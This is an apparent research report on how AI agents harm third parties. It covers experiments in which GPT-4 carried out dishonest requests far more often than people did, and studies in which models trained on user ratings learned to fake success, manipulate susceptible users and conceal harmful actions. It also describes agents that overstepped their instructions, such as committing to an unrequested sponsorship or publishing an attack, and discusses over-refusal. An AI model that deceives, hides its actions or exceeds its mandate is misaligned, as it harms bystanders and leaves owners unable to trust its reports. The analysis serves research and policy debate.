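The 15% figure is weaker evidence of deliberate dishonesty than it appears. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time. Someone picking a set of examples at random would have been honest a third of the time. Random choices can't be the whole explanation, because the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports in its summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, that between a third and a half of participants cheated as much as the dial allowed. Some participants may also have thought they were allowed to use a setting labelled "maximize profit". The result held when the researchers reworded the labels, but the new labels still presented profit as a legitimate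 priority.

A second study let 596 people decide whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method they were offered, although the researchers had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people because they made cheating easier to deny. Those who delegated were about as dishonest as the participants in the first study. People did not seem to delegate in order to cheat, but many cheated once they had a machine that would do it for them.

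Owners mostly instruct AI agents in ordinary language. When Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write such instructions, about 25% said they had asked for some cheating. That is close to the rate among people who set explicit rules and far below the rate among people who used the dial. Participants did not clearly ask for more cheating from a machine than from a person.

The grinder-hunter's instruction falls in between. "Get it for $180 or less" is plain English, but like the dial, it sets a goal and leaves the method open. Unlike the die-rolling machine, which could raise profits only by lying, a shopping agent has plenty of harmless ways to find a low price. Most people who ask for a bargain don't mean for the agent to crash a small shop's website. But if an owner begins to suspect how her agent gets its ninety-second prices, the same vague instruction lets her keep the benefit and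 truthfully say that she never asked for the harm.

The Max Planck Institute describes a ride-hailing company whose pricing algorithm encouraged drivers to move elsewhere, creating an artificial shortage that pushed up fares. The institute thinks the algorithm was probably told only to pursue profit, with no instruction to cheat.

### Whether the agent goes along

A human assistant may refuse a dishonest request that an AI agent would carry out. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, and to 975 human agents, who could earn a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. Both nearly always complied with requests to be honest. When the request was fully dishonest, such as "please cheat for the maximum", 42% of the human agents complied, while GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. The gap remained when people received the instructions meant for machines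 and GPT-4 received those meant for people.

Machines can therefore increase cheating even if nobody asks for more of it. About 150 of every 1,000 written instructions asked for full cheating. Human agents would have fully carried out about 63 of those 150, and GPT-4 about 140.

False reports of die rolls take money from a research budget, a loss few people mind. Another study used a task in which cheating took money from a charity. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, which the researchers taxed at 35% to benefit the Red Cross. In 78% of the instructions, people asked their agent to declare everything. On average, they intended a machine agent to declare 82.9% of their income, slightly less than the 85.0% they intended for a human agent.

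When told to declare none of the income, 26% of the human agents complied, while GPT-4 complied in 61% of cases. Both declared the full income 35% of the time, but 39% of the people compromised by declaring part of it, which GPT-4 rarely did. A human assistant who won't openly defy an employer may still carry out a bad instruction only in part, which gives strangers some protection that a more literal agent does not.

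Participants in the tax study gave only written instructions, so the largest effect in this research, that of the dial, comes from a game with no identifiable victim. People might turn the dial less far towards profit if a charity stood to lose from it.

The researchers also tried to make four AI models refuse. They wrote three messages and placed each either in the hidden instructions that a company gives its model or at the end of the participant's request. In the die-roll task, a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and a specific reminder that misreporting a roll is dishonest both had little effect on the three newer models. A flat prohibition at the end of the request worked on all four: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." In the tax task, the milder messages also worked on most models when placed at the end of the request.

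A prohibition that specific is easy to write for a game with one way to cheat. To protect the small shop, someone would have to anticipate the damage from rapid page requests, and an owner who likes the ninety-second price has no reason to add the prohibition herself.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current agents may not comply or respond to prohibitions in the same way. The findings about what people ask for should stay accurate for longer.

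### From cents to real purchases

Some of this evidence is encouraging for the strangers whom agents could harm. Most people were generous when they knew the consequences, 60% chose to find them out, and about three quarters of those who wrote instructions asked for honesty. Of the people who had tried both doing the task and delegating it, 74% said they would rather do it themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. They may still prefer to delegate a longer task, such as an afternoon of comparing thirty shops.

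The stakes in these games were a few dollars at most. The woman who got the ninety-second price saved $16 while the shop lost $100, so she would stop if she valued each dollar the shop lost at 16 cents or more, including any of the loss that came back to her. People who chose the even split in the original experiment acted as if they valued a stranger's dollar at 25 cents or more. By that measure, most of them would slow the agent down if they knew what it was doing.

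Real owners will probably do worse than the participants in the game, because the game made it easy to see what was right. The stranger's loss was certain, exact to the dollar and printed beside the participant's own gain. An owner might hear only that a shop's website was slow on Saturday and that her agent was one of its visitors. She can doubt that the harm was serious or that her agent caused it, as the wood-stove owners did. The participants were also giving up money that a researcher had just handed them, which may be easier than giving up a bargain. But damaging someone's business might trouble people more than leaving a fellow student with $1.

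Köbis and colleagues cite studies in which cheating on die rolls predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. These studies support using the task to tell which people are more dishonest, but they don't show that the same percentage of people will cheat in other settings. They therefore give no reason to expect that 85% of owners would direct a real agent to profit at other people's expense.

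In all these experiments, people also decided before anyone had lost anything. Many owners will find out after the harm is done, when they already have the benefit, like the gym member who told his agent to undo the cancellation and found that it couldn't. An owner who has already bought her coffee grinder may not mind changing a setting for next time, but compensating the shop would cost her money, and these games do not measure how many people would pay.

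Deciding in advance can also make people behave better. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a review that shares an author with the die-roll study, describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed than they did in person. In a game where everyone risked a loss if the group missed a shared target, groups that acted through agents met the target more often. One explanation is that a programmed agent commits its owner to a plan, so she can't abandon it out of annoyance with the other players. However, some participants earned much more than others, and most said they would have preferred to play for themselves.

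The same review treats dishonest delegation as a serious risk. The two sets of results are compatible because what an owner decides beforehand depends on what the agent asks her. If it asks how often it may reload each shop's page, she has to think about the shops, with no ninety-second bargain to tempt her. If it asks only how much she wants to save, answering is in effect the same as setting the dial.

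## Does liability make owners pay attention?

Liability can make an owner take a stranger's loss seriously even if she wouldn't otherwise care, because she may have to pay for it. Liability raises ρ, the share of the harm that falls on her, in the formula for when a check is worth making. The coffee grinder's owner expected to bear 2% of the small shop's $100 loss, and the $2 check would have been worth making if she had expected to bear more than 10%. In the version where the rapid requests saved her $16, she would have stopped them if that share had been above 11%. A one-in-eight chance of having to pay for the whole loss would be enough in both versions.

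It may be hard for even one shopkeeper in eight to win compensation. Each would have to find the owner, prove that her agent did the damage and think $100 worth suing over. If only one in fifty succeeded, a court would have to charge that owner more than $500 for a $100 loss to make checking worthwhile for her.

### How bystanders came to be protected

In March 1962 Sandra Elmore and her husband bought a new Rambler station wagon in California. She noticed that it shimmied at 60 to 65 miles an hour. Her husband could barely feel it and didn't think she should miss work to take the car in. On 29 April, a driver behind her saw sparks under the car, as if a piece of metal were dragging. The Rambler swerved across the road and hit Anna May Waters's car. An engineer testified that the drive shaft had come loose before the crash, and that nothing a driver did would have loosened it in so few miles.

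American courts had already begun to hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, meaning even if they had not been careless. But Waters had neither bought nor used the Rambler, and the trial court dismissed both women's claims. The California Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969). It reasoned that bystanders needed more protection than buyers, if anything, because buyers can inspect a product and choose a reputable maker, while bystanders usually can't do either. The following year, an Arizona court noted in *Caruth v. Mariani* that every state with strict product liability had extended it to bystanders when asked.

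The Elmores' car was shimmying, a sign that something might be wrong, and they had a chance to have it inspected. They decided not to, although Mrs. Elmore's own life was at risk. The court's opinion doesn't connect the shimmying to the drive shaft, so an inspection might not have helped. Still, Waters would have been unwise to rely on the Elmores to check their car.

Strict liability applies only if the product is defective. According to Hay and Spier's *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005), American courts traditionally refused to hold a manufacturer liable when its product worked as designed or the user meant to do harm. The grinder agent's rapid requests look like a defect if they came from a malfunction, but if they won the ninety-second price, the agent's maker could say that it worked as designed.

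### When the buyer should pay, and when the maker should

Buyers who know that a lawnmower throws stones at its user will pay extra for one with a guard, so manufacturers have a reason to fit guards even if no law requires it. They have less reason to protect the neighbour, who isn't part of the sale.

In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell analysed harm to customers separately from harm to strangers. Customers who understand a product's risk count it as part of what the product costs them. If the product harms strangers, people will buy too much of it unless the price includes that harm. Making manufacturers pay only when they are careless leaves some of the harm out of the price, because even careful manufacturers sell some products that hurt people.

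Hay and Spier extended this kind of analysis to products that both the maker and the user can make safer. A gun maker can fit a lock, for example, and a gun owner can store the gun carefully. If users can pay for all the harm they do, the best rule is to hold them liable and not the manufacturer. Users will then take proper care and want safe products, which reduce the damages they expect to pay. They will also buy the product only if it is worth its full cost, including the harm to others.

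Holding users liable stops working when they can't pay. Someone with $5,000 can lose only $5,000, even if she does $100,000 of damage, so she takes too little care and prefers a cheaper, more dangerous product. Hay and Spier propose making her pay what she can and the manufacturer pay the rest. She will still take too little care, but the manufacturer will have a reason to make the product safer, and the product's price will reflect the harm.

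Holding users liable may not work if they misjudge the risk, according to one of the paper's footnotes. An owner who has never thought about the shop's server doesn't expect a claim, so the threat of one can't influence her. According to another footnote, the results are similar when users have plenty of money but courts are unlikely to hold them responsible. In this model, an owner whom nobody can find behaves much like an owner with no money, which strengthens the case for making the manufacturer pay.

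Making the manufacturer pay for harm can backfire if some users do far more harm than others. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make and nobody can make it safer. Of every 100 people, 99 would never hurt anyone with it, and each values it at $12.99. The other person would do $300 of harm, values the product at $310.01 and has no money to pay damages.

| | Only the user is liable | The manufacturer pays what the user can't |
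|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 | $310 |
| Who buys | All 100 people | The harmful user |
| Net gain from the 99 harmless users | $296.01 | Nothing |
| Net gain from the harmful user, after subtracting the harm | 1 cent | 1 cent |

If all 100 people bought the product, a liable manufacturer would expect to pay $3 in damages per unit sold, so it would charge $13. The harmless users will pay at most $12.99, so they leave. The harmful user is then the only customer, and the price rises to $310.

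The numbers are chosen to produce an extreme result. If the harmless users valued the product at $13.50, they would keep buying it and the manufacturer would compensate the victim. The totals also don't show who bears the loss. In the first column, a stranger loses $300 and gets no compensation.

In the example, the manufacturer can't tell the two kinds of customer apart. More generally, Hay and Spier assume that manufacturers can't control how people use a product after buying it, unlike employers, who can supervise their staff. An AI company whose agents run on its own servers is more like an employer. It can limit how often an agent loads a page, charge heavy users more or drop a reckless customer. The case for holding it liable is therefore stronger than it is for a lawnmower company, except when people run an open-source agent on their own machines.

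### When liability depends on what the owner knew

Older rules about dangerous animals show how liability can discourage owners from finding things out. Under a traditional common-law rule, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for the injuries it causes, but the keeper of a tame animal is liable only if she knew it had a vicious tendency, as Ireland's Law Reform Commission explains. In Minnesota, *Clark v. Brings* (1969) also counted constructive knowledge, meaning what the owner should have known. But in *Laverty v. Hogan* (1885), the New York City Court held that owners had no duty to investigate the character of a domestic animal they did not yet know well. The law presumed its character to be good "until the contrary is made known".

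Suppose a similar rule applied to AI agents. As an invented example, say there is a one-in-ten chance that an agent has a habit that costs strangers $100 and saves its owner $16. The owner doesn't care about strangers, but any victim can find her and sue. She can check for the habit by spending $2 worth of her time, and she would stop it if she found it. Checking would therefore cost her $2 plus a tenth of the $16 saving she would lose, or $3.60 on average.

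| Rule | Expected cost if she never looks | Expected cost if she looks and fixes the problem |
|---|---|---|
| She is liable only if she knew | $0 | $3.60 |
| She is liable whether or not she knew | $10 | $3.60 |

The owner is better off not looking under the first rule, but looking saves her $6.40 under the second. If victims made her pay less than 36% of the time, she would be better off not looking under the second rule either. About 40% of participants in the laboratory games avoided learning how their choices affected a stranger, even though they had no legal reason to. A rule based on actual knowledge would have given them a legal reason to avoid learning.

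Counting what an owner should have known reduces this problem, but only if there was something for her to notice. In *Court Overrules Bard and Restores Negligence Liability*, the lawyers Russell and Mann (2025) explain that from 2006, people injured by domestic animals in New York had to show that the owner knew or should have known of the danger. The state's highest court changed this in April 2025, in a case about a dog that injured a postal worker. According to the New York Appellate Digest (2025), victims can now also sue an owner for ordinary carelessness, which could include failing to look.

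If dog injuries fell in New York relative to neighbouring states after that change, it would suggest that wider liability makes owners more careful. A null result would be harder to interpret, because many dog owners have probably never heard of the decision.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) compares releasing an AI agent to letting a wild animal loose, and suggests adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971 to agents. It acknowledges that an owner might escape liability if her agent had never behaved dangerously before. MJ Rathbun's owner could have made that argument on the day the agent published its attack on Scott Shambaugh, but it would have been much weaker a few days later, after the agent had passed on the complaints.

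If a liability rule excuses owners who didn't know about the harm, an owner who receives a complaint loses that excuse. An agent that promptly reports the harm it does would also create evidence against its owner, so some owners might prefer an agent that tells them less.

### Do owners respond when they might have to pay?

The household cases offer some evidence, although they involve official orders and fines rather than damages paid to victims. Most Irish owners whose septic tanks failed inspection repaired them, and those who got a notice knew that an inspector had found a fault in their own tank. Many American truck owners removed emission controls despite the risk of a fine, but they had little reason to expect one because federal enforcement concentrated on suppliers. The cases differ in other ways, including the grants that helped pay for Irish repairs, but they fit the idea that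 the chance of being caught matters more than the penalty set by law.

A product recall works less well if owners lose nothing by ignoring it. If too few of the Ram pickups are repaired, Cummins is penalized, not the owners. An AI company often doesn't need a recall, because it can fix an agent for every owner at once on its own servers. But owners who run agents on their own machines may have to install the fix themselves. If they behave like the many British broadband users who had never updated their routers, faulty agents will keep running unless updates are automatic.

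Insurance might make owners less careful. Suppose an owner pays $20 a year for a policy that covers every claim against her agent. Unless her premium rises after a claim, harm to strangers no longer costs her anything, and ρ returns to zero. Hay and Spier argue that carefully set compulsory insurance could lead people to buy the right amount of a dangerous product. Such insurance would not by itself make them use the product more carefully or lead manufacturers to design it better.

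However, an insurer may have a reason to look for harm when an owner has none. If 10,000 shopping agents each cost a website $7.30 a year, suing any one owner isn't worth the website's time. But an insurer that covered all the owners and had to pay the full $73,000 would save money by spending $5,000 to halve the page requests. It could also refuse to cover agents without a sensible limit on page requests. This would work only if the website could claim the full amount, since an insurer has no more reason than an owner to look for harm that nobody claims for.

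### The law in December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products, including software, first sold or put into use after 8 December 2026. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation whether or not they bought it, and they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If a victim has a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut that presumption. The company owes the victim the same amount even if someone else, such as an inattentive owner, contributed to the harm.

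These rules would still have done little for most of the strangers harmed in the known agent cases, even if the cases had happened in Europe after that date. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for things used professionally. A shop's lost sales and extra hosting bill don't qualify on their own, and neither does a stranger's lost place on a gym waiting list. Shambaugh could claim for the attack on him only if it had caused a medically recognised condition or other damage the directive covers. Victims may have other claims under national law, which the directive leaves in place.

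The directive makes manufacturers and others in the supply chain liable, not the ordinary owner of an agent. A company that builds an agent for its own use can count as the manufacturer. Free, open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. That gives owners a reason to protect their own accounts, but not to check what their agents do to other people.

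EU countries also have to write the directive into national law. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said that the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

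Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by arguing that it acted autonomously. This applies to owners as well as AI companies.

Air Canada had tried a similar argument in a Canadian case, after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount once he had flown. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became the California law, found no example of such a defence succeeding.

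The law therefore probably changes little in practice. A victim still has to prove her case, and an owner can still argue that she couldn't have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was more to blame. The first argument will often depend on what the owner knew about her agent, much as in the animal cases.

American victims may also struggle to hold developers liable. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to apply strict liability to its makers. Victims would then have to show that the company was negligent, for example in how it tested or monitored the agent.

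### Should the owner or the developer pay?

Tort law, which covers compensation for harm, usually relies on either the owner controlling an AI system or the developer being able to foresee the danger. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that agents weaken both, because the owner doesn't choose each action and the developer can't predict every task people will set.

One reason to make the owner pay is that she chose the task and benefits from it. She knows whether she needs the grinder this weekend or could wait, and only she can decide not to use an agent at all. If the developer paid for everything, she would have less reason to check on her agent. *The Agent Economy* (2026) objects that owners would keep tight control over their agents to avoid liability, which would limit what the agents could do. But for the small shop, tighter control would be an improvement. The paper suggests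 starting with liability for owners and gradually moving to insurance and deposits that agents put up to cover possible damage.

Developers can usually prevent more harm than owners can, and with less effort. One default limit on page requests can protect thousands of shops, whereas without it each owner would have to think of setting a limit. Developers also decide how much owners can see. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if an agent's design hides what its helper agents are doing, the owner's failure to step in shouldn't excuse the developer. Legal scholars cited in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) suggest that courts could also make developers give up profits they earned unjustly at other people's expense.

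In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes using the agent's log to divide responsibility. For example, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao compares such an agent to an independent contractor, whose client sets the goal but doesn't control the method and generally isn't liable for it. On this view, the developer should often bear the liability instead. The owner's liability disappears if the agent abandons the task altogether, but it can grow if she knowingly gave the agent sweeping powers or ignored warning signs.

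This seems fair to someone like Heyneman, who could hardly have expected the sponsorship deal. But it may also reward owners for giving vague instructions. In the die-roll experiments, people cheated most when they could set a goal and leave the method to the machine. The grinder's owner asked her agent only for a price of $180 or less. Under Yao's approach, she might be safer giving only that instruction than also telling the agent how often to check each shop, because choosing the method could make her responsible for it.

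Yao would also require agents to ask for confirmation before any high-risk action, including one that affects a third party. An owner who knowingly turns these checks off may bear more of the blame, though Yao would still hold the developer responsible for a badly designed system. Confirmation could help when it makes an owner think about the third party for the first time. But 86% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command. If approving an action shifts liability from the developer to an owner who didn't read the request, confirmation protects the developer more than the third party.

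Some harms call for holding both owners and developers liable. An owner who wants the ninety-second price has no reason to limit her agent unless she might have to pay for the damage. If only she is liable, and victims rarely find her, developers can still compete to sell her the fastest agent. Hay and Spier's rule would collect from her first, then from the developer for whatever she couldn't pay. For agents, it would make sense to hold the developer liable also when nobody can identify the owner. That would give developers a reason to make owners easier to find. The rule could still raise prices for careful owners, as in the $13 example, unless developers charged risky users more.

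Sharing liability becomes harder when more companies are involved. One company may make the AI model, another may host it and a third may turn it into an agent. A victim also has to work out which agent did the damage. *How to Count AIs* gives the hypothetical example of a household that lets an agent improve its slow internet connection. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Several companies' agents took part, some no longer exist, and no one can establish which one made the decision.

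The paper proposes a new kind of company, run by AI agents but owned by identifiable people. Each of the company's actions would carry a digital certificate traceable to those owners, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. If the company itself had to pay, it would need enough money to cover the damage, or victims would face the same problem as with an owner who has only $5,000.

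Lawmakers could adapt a rule from the EU's product liability directive. If a victim can't identify a manufacturer or importer in the EU, she can ask the shop that sold the product. The shop becomes liable if it doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month. A similar rule could require an AI company to identify an agent's owner or pay for the damage. The victim would still need a technical way to tell which AI company to ask, and the company would need safeguards against people who invent a complaint to learn a customer's name.

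## What happens when an agent is built to serve its owner?

Before an agent harms anyone, a developer has trained it and an owner has chosen it over other agents. Both the training and the choice can depend on how satisfied owners are with an agent's work, and owners won't rate an agent lower for harm they don't know about.

### What owners' ratings reward

Developers first train a model to predict text and then teach it to follow instructions. As *AI Agents and the Law* explains, they show it examples of good responses, collect people's judgements of its own responses, and train a second program to predict those judgements. They then adjust the model so that its behaviour scores well more often. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* calls this kind of training a promising way to make agents do what people actually want, even when the instructions are incomplete. However, the training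 relies on the judgements of people, who can assess only what they see.

Suppose an agent is booking its owner a restaurant table for Friday evening. It could carefully try one restaurant at a time, but it would be quicker to book five at once, tell the owner about the best one and never cancel the rest. The other four restaurants would each lose $40 on an empty table. The owner would see only a confirmation and how long it took.

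| | Careful way | Quick way |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 40 minutes | 1 minute |
| Cost to other restaurants | $0 | $160 |
| Owner's rating out of 10 | 7 | 9 |

Training on these ratings favours the quick way. If the agent starts by using it for one booking in ten, and each round of training doubles the odds that it chooses the higher-rated method, the agent will use the quick way for 78% of bookings after five rounds and 99% after ten. This happens even though no owner asked for empty tables, and it doesn't require anyone at the AI company to want them.

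Some owners would find out about the harm. If each of them rated the quick way 2, it would keep its lead until more than 29% of owners knew. In the invented figures for the four steps from harm to correction, an owner detected only 6% of the harm to strangers. If the same share of owners found out, the quick way's average rating would fall from 9 to 8.6.

Ratings can also train an agent to keep quiet about what it did. Suppose the agent mentions the four spare bookings, and half of all owners dislike this enough to give it a 2 instead of a 9. The quick way then averages 5.5 if the agent mentions the bookings and 9 if it doesn't. Training would therefore favour leaving them out, and the owner would lose the unprompted report that might have helped her most to notice. If the software listed every booking regardless of what the agent wrote, the quick way would average 5.5 and the careful way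 would score higher, at 7.

Experiments have produced this kind of concealment, though it harmed the users themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win the approval of simulated users. In a booking task, the models learned to claim success when the booking system had failed. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly.

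In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check.

El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) deals more directly with harm to other people. They trained models to sell products or win votes, using feedback from simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. In the election task, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. The training helped the seller or candidate but harmed the people who heard the message.

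Neither experiment measured harm to a bystander whom the raters never saw, so direct evidence for the restaurant problem is missing. A simple test would be to train one copy of an agent on ratings from people who see only the confirmation and another on ratings from people who see all five bookings, then compare how many tables each leaves empty.

The effect also depends on how much of the feedback used to train an agent comes from owners. Developers can replace people's judgements with scores from another AI model, which could read the whole action log and give the quick way a lower score. AI companies rarely publish enough about their training to show which kind of feedback matters more.

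### Which agents owners choose

Owners can favour harmful agents by switching to whichever one books them a restaurant table fastest, even if they never rate an agent. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that agents without strong moral constraints may have a competitive advantage, because they can behave well when it benefits them and still have other options.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) starts from the opposite idea, that someone may want an agent because it is constrained. If a seller can see that a buyer's agent cannot cheat, the seller may be more willing to deal fairly. The paper's mathematical model shows how this advantage could lead to its own loss.

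In the model, strangers meet once, at random, and each side either cooperates or takes advantage of the other. In Ao and Wu's example, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one side cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5.

Some people are selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation at 6 instead of its payoff of 3. They cooperate if they think the other side is at least 50% likely to do the same. But nobody can tell which type anyone else is. If conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population, that chance is too low, so everyone defects and gets a payoff of 1.

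Ao and Wu then offer everyone a free choice between two AI agents. A "moral" agent can only cooperate, and an unconstrained one does whatever its owner prefers. Each side sees which agent the other has chosen before acting. Selfish people never choose the moral agent. With conditional cooperators at 40% of the population, the model's formulas imply that 70% of them choose it, with these average payoffs:

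| | Without moral agents | With moral agents |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators with a moral agent | – | 1.20 |
| Conditional cooperators with an unconstrained agent | 1 | 1.56 |
| Selfish people | 1 | 2.12 |

Everyone does better than before, but selfish people gain most because they can exploit anyone whose agent has to cooperate. Ao and Wu assume that the higher-earning type gradually becomes more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls from 40% to about 17%. At that point nobody wants a moral agent any more, and everyone defects again. If moral agents had never existed, the share would have stayed at 40%.

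Three changes to the assumptions alter the result. If people can see the other side's agent only half the time, the decline stops at a third of the population, because a hidden constraint attracts fewer users. If the moral agent's constraint fails one time in ten, the decline goes slightly further, to between 15% and 16%. Letting people refuse to deal changes the result most. Everyone may then choose a moral agent and turn away anyone without one, in which case selfish people no longer earn more than the rest. But the model also allows outcomes in which they still do.

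Ao and Wu present no data, and they make the strong assumption that people's values follow their earnings. The strangers in their model also never meet again, so nobody can build a reputation. The bigger limitation for this report is that the harm in the model falls on the other party to a deal, who can reward a constrained agent by cooperating with it. A bystander, such as a restaurant left with an empty table, can't reward the agent that would have cancelled the booking, because it never learns that such an agent exists. So an agent that spares bystanders lacks even the temporary advantage that moral agents have in the model, unless businesses can tell which agents have limits and refuse the others.

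The bargaining studies give less reason to worry that ruthless agents do better. In Anthropic's office market, a stronger model helped but aggressive instructions did not, and misbehaviour brought no extra gain in the negotiations run by Pan and colleagues. Owners who choose agents that win may therefore be choosing capable agents more than unscrupulous ones. But the office workers barely noticed which model had served them better, so owners may choose mostly by what they can easily compare, such as speed, and in the restaurant example the harmful method is faster.

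### What an agent owes to other people

If ratings and competition push agents towards their owners' interests, developers have to decide how far to resist. Some scholars worry more that agents will serve their owners too little. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argue for agents that users control, because agents controlled by the big technology platforms would probably increase surveillance and make it harder for people to leave them.

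*AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of an owner who wants something for less than $500. Her agent finds it at $450 and $425 but buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. She may never learn about the cheaper offer. If an agent is allowed to put other interests ahead of its owner's, she has to trust that those interests aren't the company's.

The lawyer who argues one side of a case is also a respectable model of loyalty, but that system works because the other side has a lawyer too and a judge hears both. When an agent books five restaurants, nobody represents the ones left with empty tables. Kapoor and colleagues argue mainly about platforms, not bystanders, and they also call for safety standards, so their case for loyalty does not commit them to approving of such bookings.

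O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break core laws for the people they serve. A human assistant may refuse a criminal order out of conscience or fear of prison, and societies have long relied on that check. Software can't be imprisoned, and a perfectly obedient agent would remove the check. The die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues are consistent with this concern, since GPT-4 carried out fully dishonest requests more than twice as often as people did.

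Using the law as the limit also means that neither the owner nor an AI company has to invent the rules. But much of the harm in question is legal, or its legality is unsettled. No statute sets how many times a minute an agent may load a shop's page. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* accepts as a starting point that an agent should do nothing its owner couldn't legally do, but notes that the law sometimes won't cover a case or will be ambiguous.

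It therefore proposes that agents should support their users' wellbeing and follow society's norms, as well as do what users and developers intend. Norms cover many cases that laws don't. Most people know they should cancel a restaurant reservation they don't need, and an agent that has learned how people behave presumably has that information too.

It is hard to decide who should set the balance when these aims conflict. Norms differ between places, and people argue about them. Developers do most of the balancing in practice, and *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* acknowledges that they have interests of their own. An agent that judges its owner's requests may also become a nuisance, for example by refusing to haggle with a market trader it thinks is poor.

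The word "paternalistic" fits best when an agent protects its owner from herself, though people often use it for an agent that declines to hurt somebody else. Declining can still be disloyal or mistaken. For example, an agent that sees a shop's pages slow down might give up on the coffee grinder for the shop's sake when the real cause was the shop's own software update. The agent could avoid most of that problem by telling the owner what it has noticed and letting her decide, but this would not protect the shop from an owner who didn't care.

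Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, defines loyalty in more detail. A human agent has to put the client's interests ahead of their own. If a client sends an agent to buy widgets for $10,000 and the agent finds them for $9,000, the agent can't keep the difference. The agent may also do whatever they reasonably understand the job to require. *AI Agents and the Law* illustrates this implied authority with the example of a document that has to arrive by ten in the morning for no more than $100. An agent who pays $95 for a reliable courier instead of $75 for the post has probably acted within that authority, but one who pays $150 has exceeded it and owes the client the extra $50.

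Because an AI agent has no money of its own to pay compensation, Desai and Riedl (2026) don't want courts to treat software like a human agent. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, they instead use agency law to identify problems for engineers to solve. For example, an online service can use its API, the interface through which programs send it requests, to control what an agent can do. They also want developers to train agents to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest.

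The same body of law also encourages agents to disclose whom they are acting for, so that third parties can decide whether to do business with them and know who is liable if something goes wrong. If shopping agents did this, the shopkeeper would know whom to complain to.

However, the duty mainly helps people who knowingly do business with an agent. The agent that overloaded the small shop's website never bought anything there, so it never had to disclose a name. Disclosure can also hurt the owner, because a seller who knows who is buying may raise the price. A code number that only the AI company could match to the owner might protect her privacy and still let a complaint get through.

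### What developers tell their agents

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes people whose instructions Claude should weigh from people whose interests it should weigh. The first group is made up of Anthropic, businesses that build on Claude, and users. The second includes third parties.

In a negotiation, Anthropic wants Claude to be "honest and considerate toward the other party" but not to represent that party's interests. By this standard, the agent in the office market that sold a ruby for $65 instead of $35 did nothing wrong, but inventing a rival buyer would have been wrong. Users can expect Claude to respect their decisions about "things within their own life and purview", which don't include a stranger's web server.

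Anthropic also compares Claude to an employee who follows reasonable instructions without asking for reasons but refuses to commit serious ethical violations, such as breaking the law or seriously harming others. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give a business that issues it. But Anthropic also considers excessive caution harmful, so refusing is not automatically safe.

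These passages are clearest about serious harm and about people who take part in the exchange, such as the other side in a negotiation. They are less clear about a case like an empty restaurant table, where the harm is small and falls on someone outside the exchange. Another part of the document covers avoiding harm more generally, but how Claude handles small harms to absent people will still depend heavily on its judgement.

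OpenAI's equivalent, its *Model Spec* (2025), already listed preventing serious harm "to users or others" among the company's aims. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

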